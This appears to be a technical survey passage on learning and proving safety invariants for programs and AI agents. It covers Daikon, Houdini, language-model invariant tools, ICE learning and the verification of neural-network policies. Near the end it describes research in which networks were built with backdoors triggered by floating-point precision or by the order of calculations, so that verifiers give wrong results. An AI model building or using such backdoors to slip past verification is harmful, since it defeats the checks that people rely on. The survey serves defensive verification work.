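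Bobadilla and colleagues' comparison is strict because a tool's output had to match the human-written condition. One of the attacks was on BEC, a token whose code multiplied two numbers without checking for overflow. The human-written condition limits the size of the payment. Liu and colleagues count the same flaw as detected by InvCon+, because the attack would break the rule that all balances add up to the total supply. Enforcing that rule would also stop the attack, but Bobadilla and colleagues don't count it because it differs from the human-written condition.

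Proof and protection can also conflict for a logical reason. If a condition is inductive for the faulty code, the attack cannot violate it, so enforcing it cannot stop the attack. A checker that models the code correctly therefore has to delete the conditions that would have stopped the attack. Suppose the payment harness did not enforce the limit x ≤ b − r. The agent's trace could be the same, and Daikon would still propose r ≤ b. Houdini would delete it, because reserving 101 leads from (100, 0) to (100, 101). The safety proof would then fail, as it should, and the deleted candidate would point to the missing check. Developers should therefore review the candidates Houdini deletes as well as those it keeps.

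Traces proved more useful for testing the human-written conditions than for proposing them. Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 earlier transactions with these conditions in place, and 98.3% had the same outcome. One condition allowed only the governance account to call a certain function in the contract of Yearn, a savings service. In the replay, 88 of 93 earlier transactions failed under this condition because a maintenance bot routinely called the function.

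### Language models in place of templates

Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, replaced Daikon's templates with a language model. Their tool, Oca, gives the model the source code of a Java method and information about its class, and asks for up to five conditions for the method's start and up to five for its end. Oca discards malformed or trivially true conditions, inserts the rest into the program as checks and runs the project's existing tests. It reports a condition as "held" if the tests evaluated it at least once and it was never false.

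A condition written by a language model can be any Java expression, including one that changes the program's data or never finishes. If a test fails after the checks are inserted, Oca searches for the smallest set of conditions that causes the failure and disables those conditions. It also stops runs that hang and prevents one check from triggering another. A side effect that causes no test to fail can still distort the results.

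The free form lets Oca express conditions that Daikon cannot. On average, 28% of its conditions that held call a method defined in the project itself, and 5% relate more than three variables. One method in Spring, a Java framework, converts a collection to another type. Oca found that if the source type already fits the target type, the method returns the source unchanged. Daikon reported only that the method does not alter one of the object's fields.

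Arvan and colleagues took 50 conditions from each tool, and two reviewers judged them without knowing which tool had produced them. The reviewers classified 9 of Oca's conditions (18%) and 38 of Daikon's (76%) as false positives, meaning that the tests had simply failed to refute them. To see whether the conditions help find bugs, the researchers ran both tools on 25 faulty program versions, leaving out the tests that reveal the fault. A tool counted as exposing a bug if one of its conditions failed when those tests ran on the faulty version but held in all tests of the corrected version. Oca exposed 9 bugs and Daikon 4.

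Across 11 projects, Oca took 566 minutes and 27 GB of disk space, while Daikon took 2,817 minutes and 827 GB. Oca's language-model calls, all to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, cost about $55. Daikon was faster on four projects, but it could not process the full traces for one of those four and two others, so it had to work with samples.

The model's lower rate of false positives probably comes from reading the code. Daikon uses only recorded values, so it cannot tell whether a property always holds in the program or only in its tests. When Arvan and colleagues added recorded inputs and outputs to the prompt, the model sometimes focused too narrowly on the specific values and ranges it was given. The traces were more useful for filtering the model's proposals afterward.

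*SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also compared conditions from Daikon with conditions from language models, using both to locate faults in 809 Python programs. Violations of Daikon's conditions ranked the faulty line first in 3.8% of programs, compared with 32.2% for the language models' conditions. But the comparison favours the language models, because they were given the failing tests and their error messages, while Daikon was given only the passing tests.

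The conditions that Oca keeps are still unproved because, unlike the tools of Li and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues, Oca has no prover. Its 18% error rate is far too high for a safety argument, in which a single false conjunct can invalidate the conclusion. Houdini could filter Oca's output in the same way as Daikon's, if the checker can reason about the method calls in the conditions. Many of the conditions Oca keeps may be true but impossible to prove this way, because Oca does not select for inductive conditions.

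*Data-Driven Template-Free Invariant Generation* (Xia, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) also avoids templates, but without a language model. It builds conditions from a user-supplied grammar and combines them with decision trees. This requires examples of unreachable states, which traces do not contain, so the method picks random unobserved states and assumes each is unreachable until a run visits it. For the payment agent, this assumption would be right about (80, 90) and wrong about (40, 10). The method revises its condition whenever a new run contradicts it. It stops after a set number of runs without a contradiction, which bounds the probability of an error but does not rule one out.

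### Robots and conditions that hold only sometimes

Few simple conditions hold throughout a robot's operation. A drone's altitude can be almost anything during a flight, but it should be zero after landing. A detector that pools all states reports only a wide range of altitudes. In *Probabilistic Conditional System Invariant Generation with Bayesian Inference*, Stein, Elbaum and colleagues (2020) therefore searched for statements of the form P(outcome | given), the probability that one condition holds in states where another does. The probabilities also allow for sensor noise and unpredictable human operators, which would soon produce exceptions to an exact condition.

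The researchers recorded 109 variables over 34 flights of a small drone that searched for a target. The drone's developer chose 30 conditions, and combining these as outcomes and givens produced 72,347 statements. That is too many to read, so the tool ranks them by how much the given raises the probability of the outcome. The top-ranked statement concerned the detection of a partial target, which had a probability of 0.2% overall but 30% when the drone had found a possible target, was moving slowly in one direction and had received no reaction from the operator. This suggested to them that the drone should search more slowly.

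Such a finding can help an engineer, but a statement that holds with 30% probability is not an invariant, and even 99% is not enough for a proof. If each step independently preserves a condition with probability 0.99, the condition survives 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Only statements that hold without exception in the traces can be written as implications and passed to Houdini as candidates.

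The study's second system, a simulated car with 19 human participants, provides such a candidate. Whenever the car was driving itself and its sensor reported a pedestrian, the throttle was at zero. The traces also showed that the car turned sharply and accelerated to get around cyclists, which its designers had not known. Both are regularities in the data, and only someone who knows what the car should do can tell that the first is desirable and the second may be a defect.

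### What changes with learned systems

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, a template that relates two of them has 499,500 possible pairs, and one that relates three has 166,167,000 triples. These figures are for one template at one point in the program, and they include each combination only once, even though x ≤ y and y ≤ x are different conditions. Stein and colleagues also found that their tool's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables.

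Some of these candidates survive by chance. If two unrelated variables are equally likely to be in either order, they have the same order in five independent states with probability 1/16. That would leave about 31,000 meaningless inequalities among the 499,500 pairs, while twenty independent states would leave about one. But successive states in a trace are usually similar, so a long trace may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent states. Large traces also take a lot of storage and computation. Arvan and colleagues had collected 2.3 TB of data before Daikon failed on the full trace of Netty, a Java networking library.

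For a system that works from images, the templates do not produce meaningful properties. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which form over 11 billion pairs. Even if a computer could test every pair, an inequality between two pixels does not express that a pedestrian is on the road. Embeddings, the lists of numbers with which neural networks represent text or images, have the same problem. A single number in an embedding usually has no fixed meaning, and retraining the network can change what it represents. Language models cannot easily fill this gap as they do in Oca, because Oca's model reads source code with named variables and methods, and a network's weights contain nothing comparable.

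Developers can avoid the problem by first computing a few meaningful variables, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. In the car study, experts selected 7 of the 32 recorded variables. The candidate invariants are then readable, but they describe only what the sensor reported. If the sensor misses a pedestrian, the condition on the throttle can hold while the car hits someone.

A well-trained policy produces less informative traces because it avoids the states that would refute a false candidate invariant. If a payment agent always keeps a reserve of 50, its traces will never refute b ≥ 50, however long it runs. Similarly, if an agent has always requested approval before a large payment, its traces will make approval appear to be an invariant. Rules mined from language-model agents can have this weakness too.

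If the proof must cover every policy, the traces do not have to come from the agent. A developer with a test copy of the harness can let a program choose random permitted moves, which would soon refute both b ≥ 50 and the multiples of 10. Houdini would delete any remaining candidates that only describe the agent's habits, since the harness does not enforce them. But if safety depends on the policy, as it does for the car, the proof needs some of these habits. The transition rule must then include the neural network, and the checker must establish that the network keeps the throttle at zero in every state that satisfies the candidate, including states unlike any in the traces.

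## Repairing invariants with counterexamples: ICE learning

To invent a condition that is missing from Houdini's list, a learner needs information about what was wrong with its last candidate. *ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014) presents a framework in which a checker gives the learner this information. ICE stands for implications, counterexamples and examples, the three kinds of data that the learner receives. The learner receives only individual states and steps, not the transition rule, and it looks for a simple condition that fits them.

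### The ICE sample

An ICE sample has three parts:

- E is a set of examples, which are states that the invariant must include. The starting state (100, 0) is one, and so is every state in a trace.
- C is a set of counterexamples, which are states that the invariant must exclude, such as the overdrawn state (−40, 0).
- I is a set of implication pairs. Each consists of a state s and a successor s′. If the invariant includes s, it must also include s′.

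A candidate H is consistent with the sample if it meets all of these requirements:

E ⊆ H, C ∩ H = ∅, and s ∈ H ⇒ s′ ∈ H for every pair (s, s′) in I

In each round, the learner proposes a consistent candidate and the checker tests it against the three proof conditions. If the candidate fails the start requirement, the checker adds an example. If it fails the safety requirement, the checker adds a counterexample, and if it fails preservation, the checker adds an implication pair. The search succeeds when a candidate passes all three tests. It also ends if a chain of pairs leads from an example to a counterexample, because the system can then reach an unsafe state.

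### Why labels are not enough

Suppose the learner infers b ≥ 50 from the payment agent's traces. This condition holds at the start and excludes overdrafts, but "pay" leads from (60, 20), where it holds, to (40, 0), where it fails. The learner could repair it by including (40, 0) or by excluding (60, 20). A checker that can return only labels has to choose one of these repairs, but it has no basis for the choice because no invariant is known yet. Garg and colleagues point out that many earlier algorithms simply picked one.

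The agent can reach (60, 20) by reserving 40, paying and then reserving 20, so every invariant must include this state. If the checker wrongly labels it a counterexample, no invariant is consistent with the sample any more, so the search fails.

A checker that returns the pair itself does not have to guess how to label its states. Every inductive invariant satisfies the pair, so the answer never rules out a correct solution, a property Garg and colleagues call honesty. The rejected candidate violates the pair, so the learner makes progress because it cannot propose that candidate again. A checker that returns only labels sometimes has to give up either honesty or progress.

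The table shows one way the search could continue:

| Candidate | Checker's answer | What the next candidate must do |
|---|---|---|
| b ≥ 50 | Pair (60, 20) → (40, 0) | Include (40, 0) or exclude (60, 20) |
| b ≥ 0 | Pair (10, 50) → (−40, 0) | Exclude (10, 50) |
| r ≤ b | Counterexample (−5, −10) | Exclude (−5, −10) |
| 0 ≤ r ≤ b | All three requirements hold | |

The learner first lowers its bound on b, which admits (40, 0). In the next pair, the second state, (−40, 0), is unsafe, so the learner must also exclude the first, (10, 50). It does this with the condition r ≤ b, then adds r ≥ 0 to exclude (−5, −10).

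The search could easily take longer. After the second round, b > 10 also fits the whole sample, and a learner biased toward short conditions might well propose it. The checker would then return the pair (20, 15) → (5, 0).

Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that searches an array of 100 numbers. The array has a 1 at position p, between 25 and 74, and the program sets j to 1 when it finds a 1 at position i. The condition that j = 1 whenever i > 50 fits all the labelled states, which come from the beginning and end of the search, but it is not inductive. When p = 25, one step leads from i = 50 and j = 0, which satisfies the condition, to i = 51 and j = 0, which violates it. With this pair and others like it, their learner found the correct condition, j = 1 whenever i > p.

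### When the search ends

A learner that proposes only consistent candidates never repeats one. If it chooses from a finite set of conditions that includes at least one sufficient inductive invariant, it must eventually find one, because the checker's answers never rule out such an invariant. Garg and colleagues call this property strong convergence, and it holds whichever of the possible answers the checker gives.

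There are infinitely many conditions with numbers, so it is not enough for a learner to propose any condition consistent with the sample. It might propose r ≤ 30, receive the pair (100, 30) → (100, 31), propose r ≤ 31, and continue like this indefinitely. The ICE learner avoids this by limiting both the structure of the formula and the size of its constants. Within these limits, it uses a constraint solver to search for a combination of inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c that fits the sample. It raises the limits only when no such combination exists.

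Garg and colleagues prove that this learner strongly converges if an invariant of this form exists. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds, and if no such invariant exists, the search may never end. Each round can also be slow, because the solver has to classify the states in every pair, and the number of possible classifications grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

Their tool found a sufficient invariant for every program in their test set, while each of the four tools they compared it with failed on several. One of the four, the geometric learner of Sharma and colleagues, uses only labelled states. Its success depended heavily on which test runs supplied the states, and it found no sufficient invariant for several programs despite many attempts with different tests.

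### Decision trees: ICE-DT

Garg, Neider and colleagues replaced the constraint solver with a faster learner, ICE-DT, in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*. ICE-DT builds a decision tree. Each internal node tests whether an attribute, such as b, r or r − b, is below some threshold, and each leaf marks the states that reach it as included or excluded. The candidate invariant is the set of included states.

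Ordinary tree learning needs a label for every state, but the states in an implication pair often have none. ICE-DT assigns these labels as it builds the tree:

1. It spreads the known labels along the pairs. If the sample includes s, it includes s′ as well, and if the sample excludes s′, it excludes s as well.
2. It chooses a test, splits the states into two branches and finishes one branch before starting the other.
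3. When a branch contains no excluded states, it becomes an "include" leaf, and all its unlabelled states become included. A branch that contains excluded states but no included ones becomes an "exclude" leaf in the same way.
4. After each leaf, it spreads the new labels along the pairs again.

For example, a sample might contain the examples (100, 0) and (100, 30), the counterexample (−40, 0), and the pairs (60, 20) → (40, 0) and (10, 50) → (−40, 0). The first step excludes (10, 50). If the tree tests r > 0 and then tests b > 10 in the branch where r is positive, one leaf contains (100, 30) and the unlabelled state (60, 20), so ICE-DT includes both. The pair (60, 20) → (40, 0) then requires ICE-DT to include (40, 0) too, so that state is already labelled when ICE-DT starts on the other branch.

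Garg and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a tree consistent with the sample, whichever tests it chooses. Including an unlabelled state is safe because it cannot lead to an excluded one, or step 1 or 4 would already have excluded it. A similar argument applies to excluding it. The theorem assumes that the attributes distinguish any two states, and it guarantees only that the tree fits the sample, so the checker still has to determine whether the tree is an invariant.

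The choice of tests affects how quickly the search finds one. The usual measure is information gain, which depends on the share of included states in each branch. To account for unlabelled pairs, ICE-DT can estimate this share as the positive solution x of

i·x² + (p + n − i)·x − p = 0

where p is the number of included states, n the number of excluded states and i the number of pairs with two unlabelled states. In the example, p = 2, n = 2 and i = 1, so x is about 0.56. Ignoring the pair would give 0.5. The estimate is higher because including s also means including s′, while excluding s leaves s′ open. A second version of ICE-DT uses ordinary information gain but subtracts a penalty for tests that separate the two states of a pair. When the researchers ignored pairs in choosing tests, the trees were 20% larger on average, and on some simple programs the search never ended.

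With a limit of 60 seconds per program, both versions of ICE-DT found an invariant for every one of more than 50 programs. The constraint-solver learner timed out on five. It took 244 seconds in total on the programs it solved, compared with 57 and 49 seconds for the two versions of ICE-DT. ICE-DT also performed better when the researchers added three irrelevant variables to a program. This is encouraging for learning from agents' logs, which contain many such variables, although the test added only three.

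The learner may search forever even if every tree it proposes fits the sample, because thresholds can be any number. To guarantee that the search ends, the learner can limit the thresholds and raise the limit only when no tree within it fits the sample. If some invariant needs thresholds no larger than c, a fitting tree always exists once the limit reaches c, so the limit never goes higher. The learner then chooses from finitely many conditions without repeating any, so it must find an invariant.

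### Which attributes the tree can test

A tree can express r ≤ b in a single test if it has the attribute r − b. With only b and r, it must approximate the diagonal boundary in steps. If the agent starts with 100, this takes about a hundred thresholds for each variable. If the agent can start with any balance, no finite tree is enough, because a tree cannot distinguish a reservation slightly below the balance from one slightly above it once the values exceed its largest threshold.

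ICE-DT usually lists all sums and differences of two variables as attributes, but the list becomes long and may still lack the right one. In *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes*, Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl (2022) derive attributes from the sample instead. They enclose the examples in convex regions, merge regions as long as the result contains no counterexample, and use the boundaries of the final regions as attributes.

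The regions would make poor candidates because they fit the sample too closely. For instance, a region around a few recorded states has an upper limit on b, but an invariant for arbitrary starting balances must not have one. The decision tree tends to drop such limits because it uses only the boundaries it needs to separate the examples from the counterexamples. On a set of competition benchmarks from 2019, the method solved significantly more problems than the researchers' own version of ICE-DT with listed attributes.

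### Several premises: Horn-ICE

An implication pair connects one state to one successor, but some proofs involve several unknown conditions at once. Suppose two payment agents share an account, and the learner is looking for a condition I₁ on (b, r₁) and a condition I₂ on (b, r₂). If both agents have reserved 60 from a balance of 100 and agent 2 pays, agent 1 is left with a reservation of 60 against a balance of 40. The checker's answer then has two premises:

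I₁(100, 60) ∧ I₂(100, 60) ⇒ I₁(40, 60)

Agent 1 could overdraw the account from (40, 60), so I₁ must exclude that state. The learner must therefore exclude (100, 60) from I₁ or I₂. If the checker could return only ordinary pairs, it would have to choose arbitrarily which condition was wrong.

Procedure calls lead to the same situation. The state after a call depends on the caller's state and on what the procedure returns, and the learner may be looking for a condition on each. D'Souza and colleagues extended ICE to such answers and named the result Horn-ICE after Horn clauses, which are logical rules with any number of premises and at most one conclusion. Their decision-tree learner processes a sample of these clauses in polynomial time. In their experiments, it found invariants for both sequential and concurrent programs.

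The two payment agents also show that separate conditions can fail to prove a safe system safe. Suppose the harness keeps the sum of both reservations within the balance, so the account is safe. Either agent can still reserve 60 while the other has reserved nothing, so I₁ and I₂ must both include (100, 60), which contradicts the clause above. The proof needs a condition that mentions both reservations, such as r₁ + r₂ ≤ b.

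### How many queries inference needs

The convergence theorems guarantee that a search ends, but it could take impractically long. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* examines how many queries a learner needs when the state is a list of n true-or-false variables and a fairly short invariant exists. A query names two conditions, α and β, and asks whether every step from a state that satisfies α leads to a state that satisfies β. Checking whether a candidate is inductive is the special case in which α and β are the same. The paper proves three results:

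- Deciding whether a system has an invariant of polynomial length is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class ask whether some choice works in every case, and researchers generally believe that the hardest of them are harder than any problem in NP.
- For some systems, every algorithm that learns about the system only through such queries needs a number of queries that is exponential in n. This holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between queries.
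- For one family of systems, a learner that uses only inductiveness checks, as ICE does, needs exponentially many queries. A simple version of property-directed reachability (PDR), an algorithm that uses different conditions for α and β, needs only polynomially many.

The payment agent shows why PDR's queries are useful. After the pair (10, 50) → (−40, 0), the learner has to exclude (10, 50), but excluding bad states one at a time would take too long. The learner can instead query whether the agent can reach any state with r > b in at most one step from the start. The agent cannot, so the learner excludes all such states. This shortcut is risky because it can also exclude reachable states. For example, the agent cannot reach a state with b < 100 in one step, because it must reserve money before spending any, but it can reach one in two. The full PDR algorithm therefore keeps a sequence of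 candidates and does not commit to any one generalization.

All three results concern the worst case, and the advantage over ICE applies to one specially constructed family. The results extend to systems with numbers only through predicate abstraction. The two query results do not apply to algorithms that read the program's text, such as language models, but the Σ₂ᵖ result holds for any algorithm.

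Some kinds of invariants are much easier to find than others. Houdini efficiently finds invariants that are conjunctions of conditions from a given list. *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues, 2021) identifies a larger group, the invariants that satisfy the fence condition. An invariant's boundary consists of the excluded states that would satisfy it if a single variable changed. The fence condition requires that every boundary state can lead to an unsafe state within k steps.

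For example, a payment agent might have three flags, for approval, a verified payee and sufficient funds, with an invariant that requires all three to be true. The boundary consists of the states where exactly one flag is false. The invariant meets the fence condition if the agent can make a forbidden payment within k steps from every boundary state. This condition helps a learner that starts from a state inside the invariant and generalizes by dropping one requirement at a time. If the learner drops a requirement that the invariant needs, it admits a boundary state, and a search of the next k steps would reveal the mistake.

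Feldman and colleagues prove that under this condition, an algorithm with access to a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables has a solution) finds certain invariants in a linear number of rounds. These invariants have a short form that joins groups of conditions with "or" and negates no variables. A more complex algorithm also handles invariants with negation in a constant number of groups. Every safe system of this kind has an invariant that satisfies the fence condition for some k, but k may be too large to search and the invariant may be too long to write down.

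Adding a variable that summarizes others also prevents any invariant that does not mention the new variable from satisfying the condition. Such variables are common in agent logs, and analysts sometimes have to add them to make the state complete.

### Language models as learners

A language model can read the program and guess which conditions matter, but it often fails to combine them correctly. LimICE, which Fan and colleagues published in July 2026, therefore divides the work between a language model and an ICE learner:

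1. The language model proposes simple conditions without "and" or "or". LimICE adds conditions from the program itself, such as its branch tests.
2. A search program combines them into a candidate lemma. The lemma must include every example, satisfy every pair and exclude at least one counterexample.
3. An SMT solver checks that the lemma holds at the start and that every step preserves it, assuming the lemmas already proved.
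4. Each proved lemma removes the counterexamples it excludes from the sample, along with the pairs whose first state it excludes.
5. If no combination works, ICE-DT tries to build the missing lemma from the remaining sample for up to 30 rounds. The language model then gets another turn, and if it has no new ideas, LimICE asks it to explain why the lemmas so far are not enough.

For the payment agent, proving r ≤ b removes the pair (10, 50) → (−40, 0), which would otherwise rule out b ≥ 0 as the next lemma.

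With DeepSeek V3.2 as the language model, Fan and colleagues measured how much the components contribute to LimICE's results on linear problems:

| Method | Linear problems solved (of 367) |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 195 |
| ICE-DT alone | 247 |
| Language model with lemma search | 322 |
| Full LimICE | 349 |

Proving one lemma at a time helped most on nonlinear problems. With the same suggestions from the language model, it solved 46 of the 50, while a method that assembles the whole invariant at once solved 36. ICE-DT was most useful with weak models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LimICE solved 326 linear problems, and ICE-DT finished 39 of these.

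Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, asked whether such invariants speed up UAutomizer, an existing verifier that already finds invariants without a language model. For each suggested invariant, Quokka checks in parallel whether it always holds and whether the program's assertion follows from it. The benchmark has 866 programs averaging 52 lines. The largest collection in LimICE's tests comes from an earlier benchmark whose programs average 18 lines.

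GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, did best of the nine models tested. Quokka verified 710 of its invariants, but these helped solve only 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone within 60 seconds. With 500 seconds per program, the gain fell to one. Generating eight suggestions per program and keeping the fastest raised the gain to 25 programs at 60 seconds and three at 500 seconds.

Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time. In 23 of them, the model had repeated the program's assertion or changed it slightly, and in 9 it had proposed a trivial condition, such as a simple bound. Only 7 of the 50 conditions were false, but many of them did not make the proof easier.

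The two studies do not contradict each other. Fan and colleagues did not compare LimICE with UAutomizer, so their results do not show how many of the problems a strong conventional verifier could also have solved. When Wei and colleagues ran Clause2Inv, the strongest language-model competitor in Fan and colleagues' comparison, with GPT-5.2 on their longer programs, it solved 13 more than UAutomizer within 60 seconds and one more than UAutomizer within 500 seconds.

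They also disagree about how much repair a suggestion needs. Wei and colleagues argue that elaborate repair becomes unnecessary as models improve, and Quokka does not use it. But UAutomizer can fill gaps in a proof, so it may be able to verify a condition like b ≥ 0 that is true but not inductive. A tool that uses an SMT solver to check only the three proof conditions has to find the rest of the invariant itself.

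### What carries over to agents

If the harness enforces the safety property, ICE works for an agent as it does for a program. The checker tests the harness's rules, and it makes no difference to the learner that a language model chooses the actions. Without a transition rule, however, there is no checker, and traces cannot substitute for one.

The reason is that the agent reached both states in each recorded step, so both are already examples and the step adds nothing as an implication pair. The pair (10, 50) → (−40, 0) was informative because it begins in a state that no run visits. The traces of a safe agent therefore supply only the examples E, and the condition "true" fits any set of examples.

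A developer with a simulator can record some of the missing pairs by starting the agent in such states. But if the policy is a language model, a single state may require many attempts. For example, the model may ask for clarification in the first nine attempts and produce the missing pair only in the tenth, when it makes the payment.

Logging errors are another problem, because ICE treats every example as correct. Tree learners normally limit the effect of errors in the data by pruning branches that fit only a few cases, but ICE-DT can't do this because its tree must match the sample exactly. Suppose a faulty log contains the state (20, 30), which the agent never reached. Paying would lead from there to (−10, 0), so the search would wrongly show that a safe agent can overdraw its account. Developers would have to reproduce the run from the starting state before trusting such a result.

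Even with a transition rule, the checker may be unable to decide whether a candidate is inductive. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to checkers that fail to prove some true statements. When a proof fails, the learner uses what the checker could not prove to choose another combination of conditions from a fixed list. The search can then continue, but the final candidate still needs a proof that covers every state. If safety depends on the agent's policy, that proof also has to cover the neural network.

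## Checking an invariant when the policy is a neural network

Until now, the payment agent's harness has rejected any reservation larger than b − r, so r ≤ b held whatever the policy did. Without this guard, the account is safe only if the policy never reserves more than b − r. The three proof conditions stay the same, but the transition rule now includes the network's weights.

### The payment agent without its guard

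Suppose that amounts can be any real number and that the policy is a network with a single neuron. Whenever the agent makes a reservation, the network sets its size x:

x = max(0, (b − r)/2 + 3)

The function max(0, a) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive input a unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The agent may pay at any time. Paying does not change b − r, the money still free, because b and r both fall by the amount paid. A reservation changes the free money from d to d/2 − 3, so five reservations in a row give:

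100 → 47 → 20.5 → 7.25 → 0.625 → −2.6875

Every trace with up to four reservations supports r ≤ b, but the fifth reservation breaks it. The next payment then overdraws the account.

A checker finds the fault without simulating a run. It searches for a value of d with d ≥ 0 and d/2 − 3 < 0, and every d from 0 to just under 6 is a solution. At d = 2, for example, the policy reserves 4. An ICE learner would normally respond to such a counterexample by changing the candidate, but no change would help here because the agent actually reaches d = 0.625. The developer has to change the policy instead.

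Dropping the "+ 3" makes 0 ≤ r ≤ b inductive again. The policy then reserves half of the free money, so d becomes d/2, which is nonnegative whenever d was. Every reservation therefore preserves r ≤ b, and it preserves 0 ≤ r because the policy never reserves a negative amount.

### Encoding a ReLU network

For a larger network, a program translates each neuron into a constraint. If a is the weighted sum that enters the neuron and x is its output, the constraint for an SMT solver is:

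(a ≥ 0 and x = a) or (a < 0 and x = 0)

The solver receives these constraints and the rest of the transition rule, then searches as before for a step that breaks the candidate invariant. If the network chooses from a list of actions instead of computing an amount, further constraints require the chosen action to have the highest output.

A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, needs a different encoding. Suppose that a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let z be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The neuron then becomes four inequalities:

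x ≥ 0, x ≥ a, x ≤ u·z, x ≤ a − l·(1 − z)

Setting z = 1 forces x = a, and setting z = 0 forces x = 0.

In both encodings, each neuron has two cases, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

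The checker needs to consider only one case for some neurons. In the payment example, r ≤ b implies that the neuron's input is at least 3, so the checker can skip the case where its output is 0. Only unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative in the states under consideration, increase the number of combinations to check. A candidate that allows a wider range of states usually leaves more neurons unstable.

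### Bounds that are fast but loose

Bound propagation avoids the cases by calculating limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs. The simplest version uses intervals. The safe payment policy reserves half of the free money d, so if d lies between 0 and 100, the reservation x lies between 0 and 50. Subtracting these intervals puts the remaining money d − x between −50 and 100, so the calculation cannot prove that it never falls below zero. The true range is 0 to 50, but the intervals don't capture the fact that the policy makes large reservations only when a lot of money is free.

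Splitting the range of d into smaller pieces helps, except for the piece that begins at 0. If d lies between 0 and 1, interval bounds still give −0.5 as the lowest possible value of the remaining money. Linear bound propagation avoids this problem because it expresses each bound as a linear function of the inputs. It keeps x = d/2 and calculates d − x = d/2, which is never negative, so it proves the invariant.

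Linear bounds are exact here because the only neuron is stable. At an unstable neuron, the ReLU function bends, so the method has to enclose it between straight lines. If the neuron's input a lies between −2 and 2, the upper line is (a + 2)/2. At a = 0, this line allows an output of 1, but the true output is 0. Such errors add up over many neurons and layers.

According to *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the best verifiers for single networks combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound search. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the input region or an unstable neuron's two cases and calculates new bounds for each part. It can process many parts in parallel on GPUs. Loose bounds never cause the verifier to accept a false invariant, but they can leave a true one unproved or require so many splits that the search takes too long.

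### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

These methods usually treat the network as a function of real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Szász and colleagues give an example in double precision with rounding down. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The choice of precision can also change the result, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

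If a payment policy calculated its reservation from such a sum when r = b, one computer would reserve nothing and another would reserve 1, breaking r ≤ b. The result can even vary on one machine, because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier's bounds can be correct for the real-valued network but wrong for the deployed one. They also built networks with backdoors triggered by the precision or order of the calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Because these networks were designed to defeat verifiers, the experiment does not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. But it does show that a proof must account for the deployment hardware and software if an attacker could have supplied the network.

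Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the proof would still be about the real-valued network. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative, because its rounding error is bounded and a proof can account for it.

### Policy predicate abstraction

In the payment example, the checker already had the right candidate. Policy predicate abstraction builds a candidate and checks it against the network in a single procedure. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced it for agents whose state consists of bounded integers and whose network chooses from a fixed list of actions. Like TriCEGAR, it uses a list of conditions to group states, but it takes the steps between these abstract states from the transition rule and the network, not from a log:

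1. The procedure starts with every abstract state that contains a starting state.
2. For each abstract state A it has reached, it asks a solver whether some state in A makes the network choose an action that leads to another abstract state, A′. If so, it adds A′.
3. It repeats this until it finds no new abstract states. If none of those it has reached contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

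The reached abstract states together then form an inductive invariant. They include every starting state and every successor of their members, because the solver would have found any step to another abstract state and the procedure would have added that state. The last check establishes the safety requirement.

Each query involves one decision, so it needs only one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, which searches for an unsafe run of a given length, needs a copy for every step. In the 2022 experiments, it checked at most 12 steps before reaching its time or memory limit, and for some policies it did not complete even one.

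The original method required the user to supply the conditions. Too few conditions produce large abstract states, so each query covers a wide range of inputs and takes a lot of computation, while too many conditions produce too many abstract states. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice of conditions with counterexample-guided refinement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

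The safe payment policy illustrates this, although the tool does not handle real-valued amounts. Suppose the only condition is b ≥ 0. The abstract state b ≥ 0 contains (10, 50), from which paying overdraws the account, so the abstraction includes a one-payment path from the start to an overdraft. This path is spurious, because paying in the actual starting state (100, 0) leaves the balance at 100. To remove it, the algorithm works out what must be true before a payment for b ≥ 0 to be true afterward. It replaces b with b − r, which gives b − r ≥ 0, or r ≤ b, the condition the proof was missing. With both conditions, the procedure reaches only one abstract state, in which b ≥ 0 and r ≤ b, and no move leads out of it.

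A path can also be spurious because of the network. Suppose a path to an unsafe state requires a payment, and the agent arrives in the relevant abstract state at (70, 20). The network would pay at (70, 50), which belongs to the same abstract state, but at (70, 20) it makes another reservation. The algorithm then adds the condition r < 50 to separate the two states. This condition only roughly approximates where the network's decision changes, so the algorithm may have to add many such conditions.

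Every refinement separates states that were grouped together. There are finitely many states, so given enough time, the search always ends with a proof or a real unsafe run.

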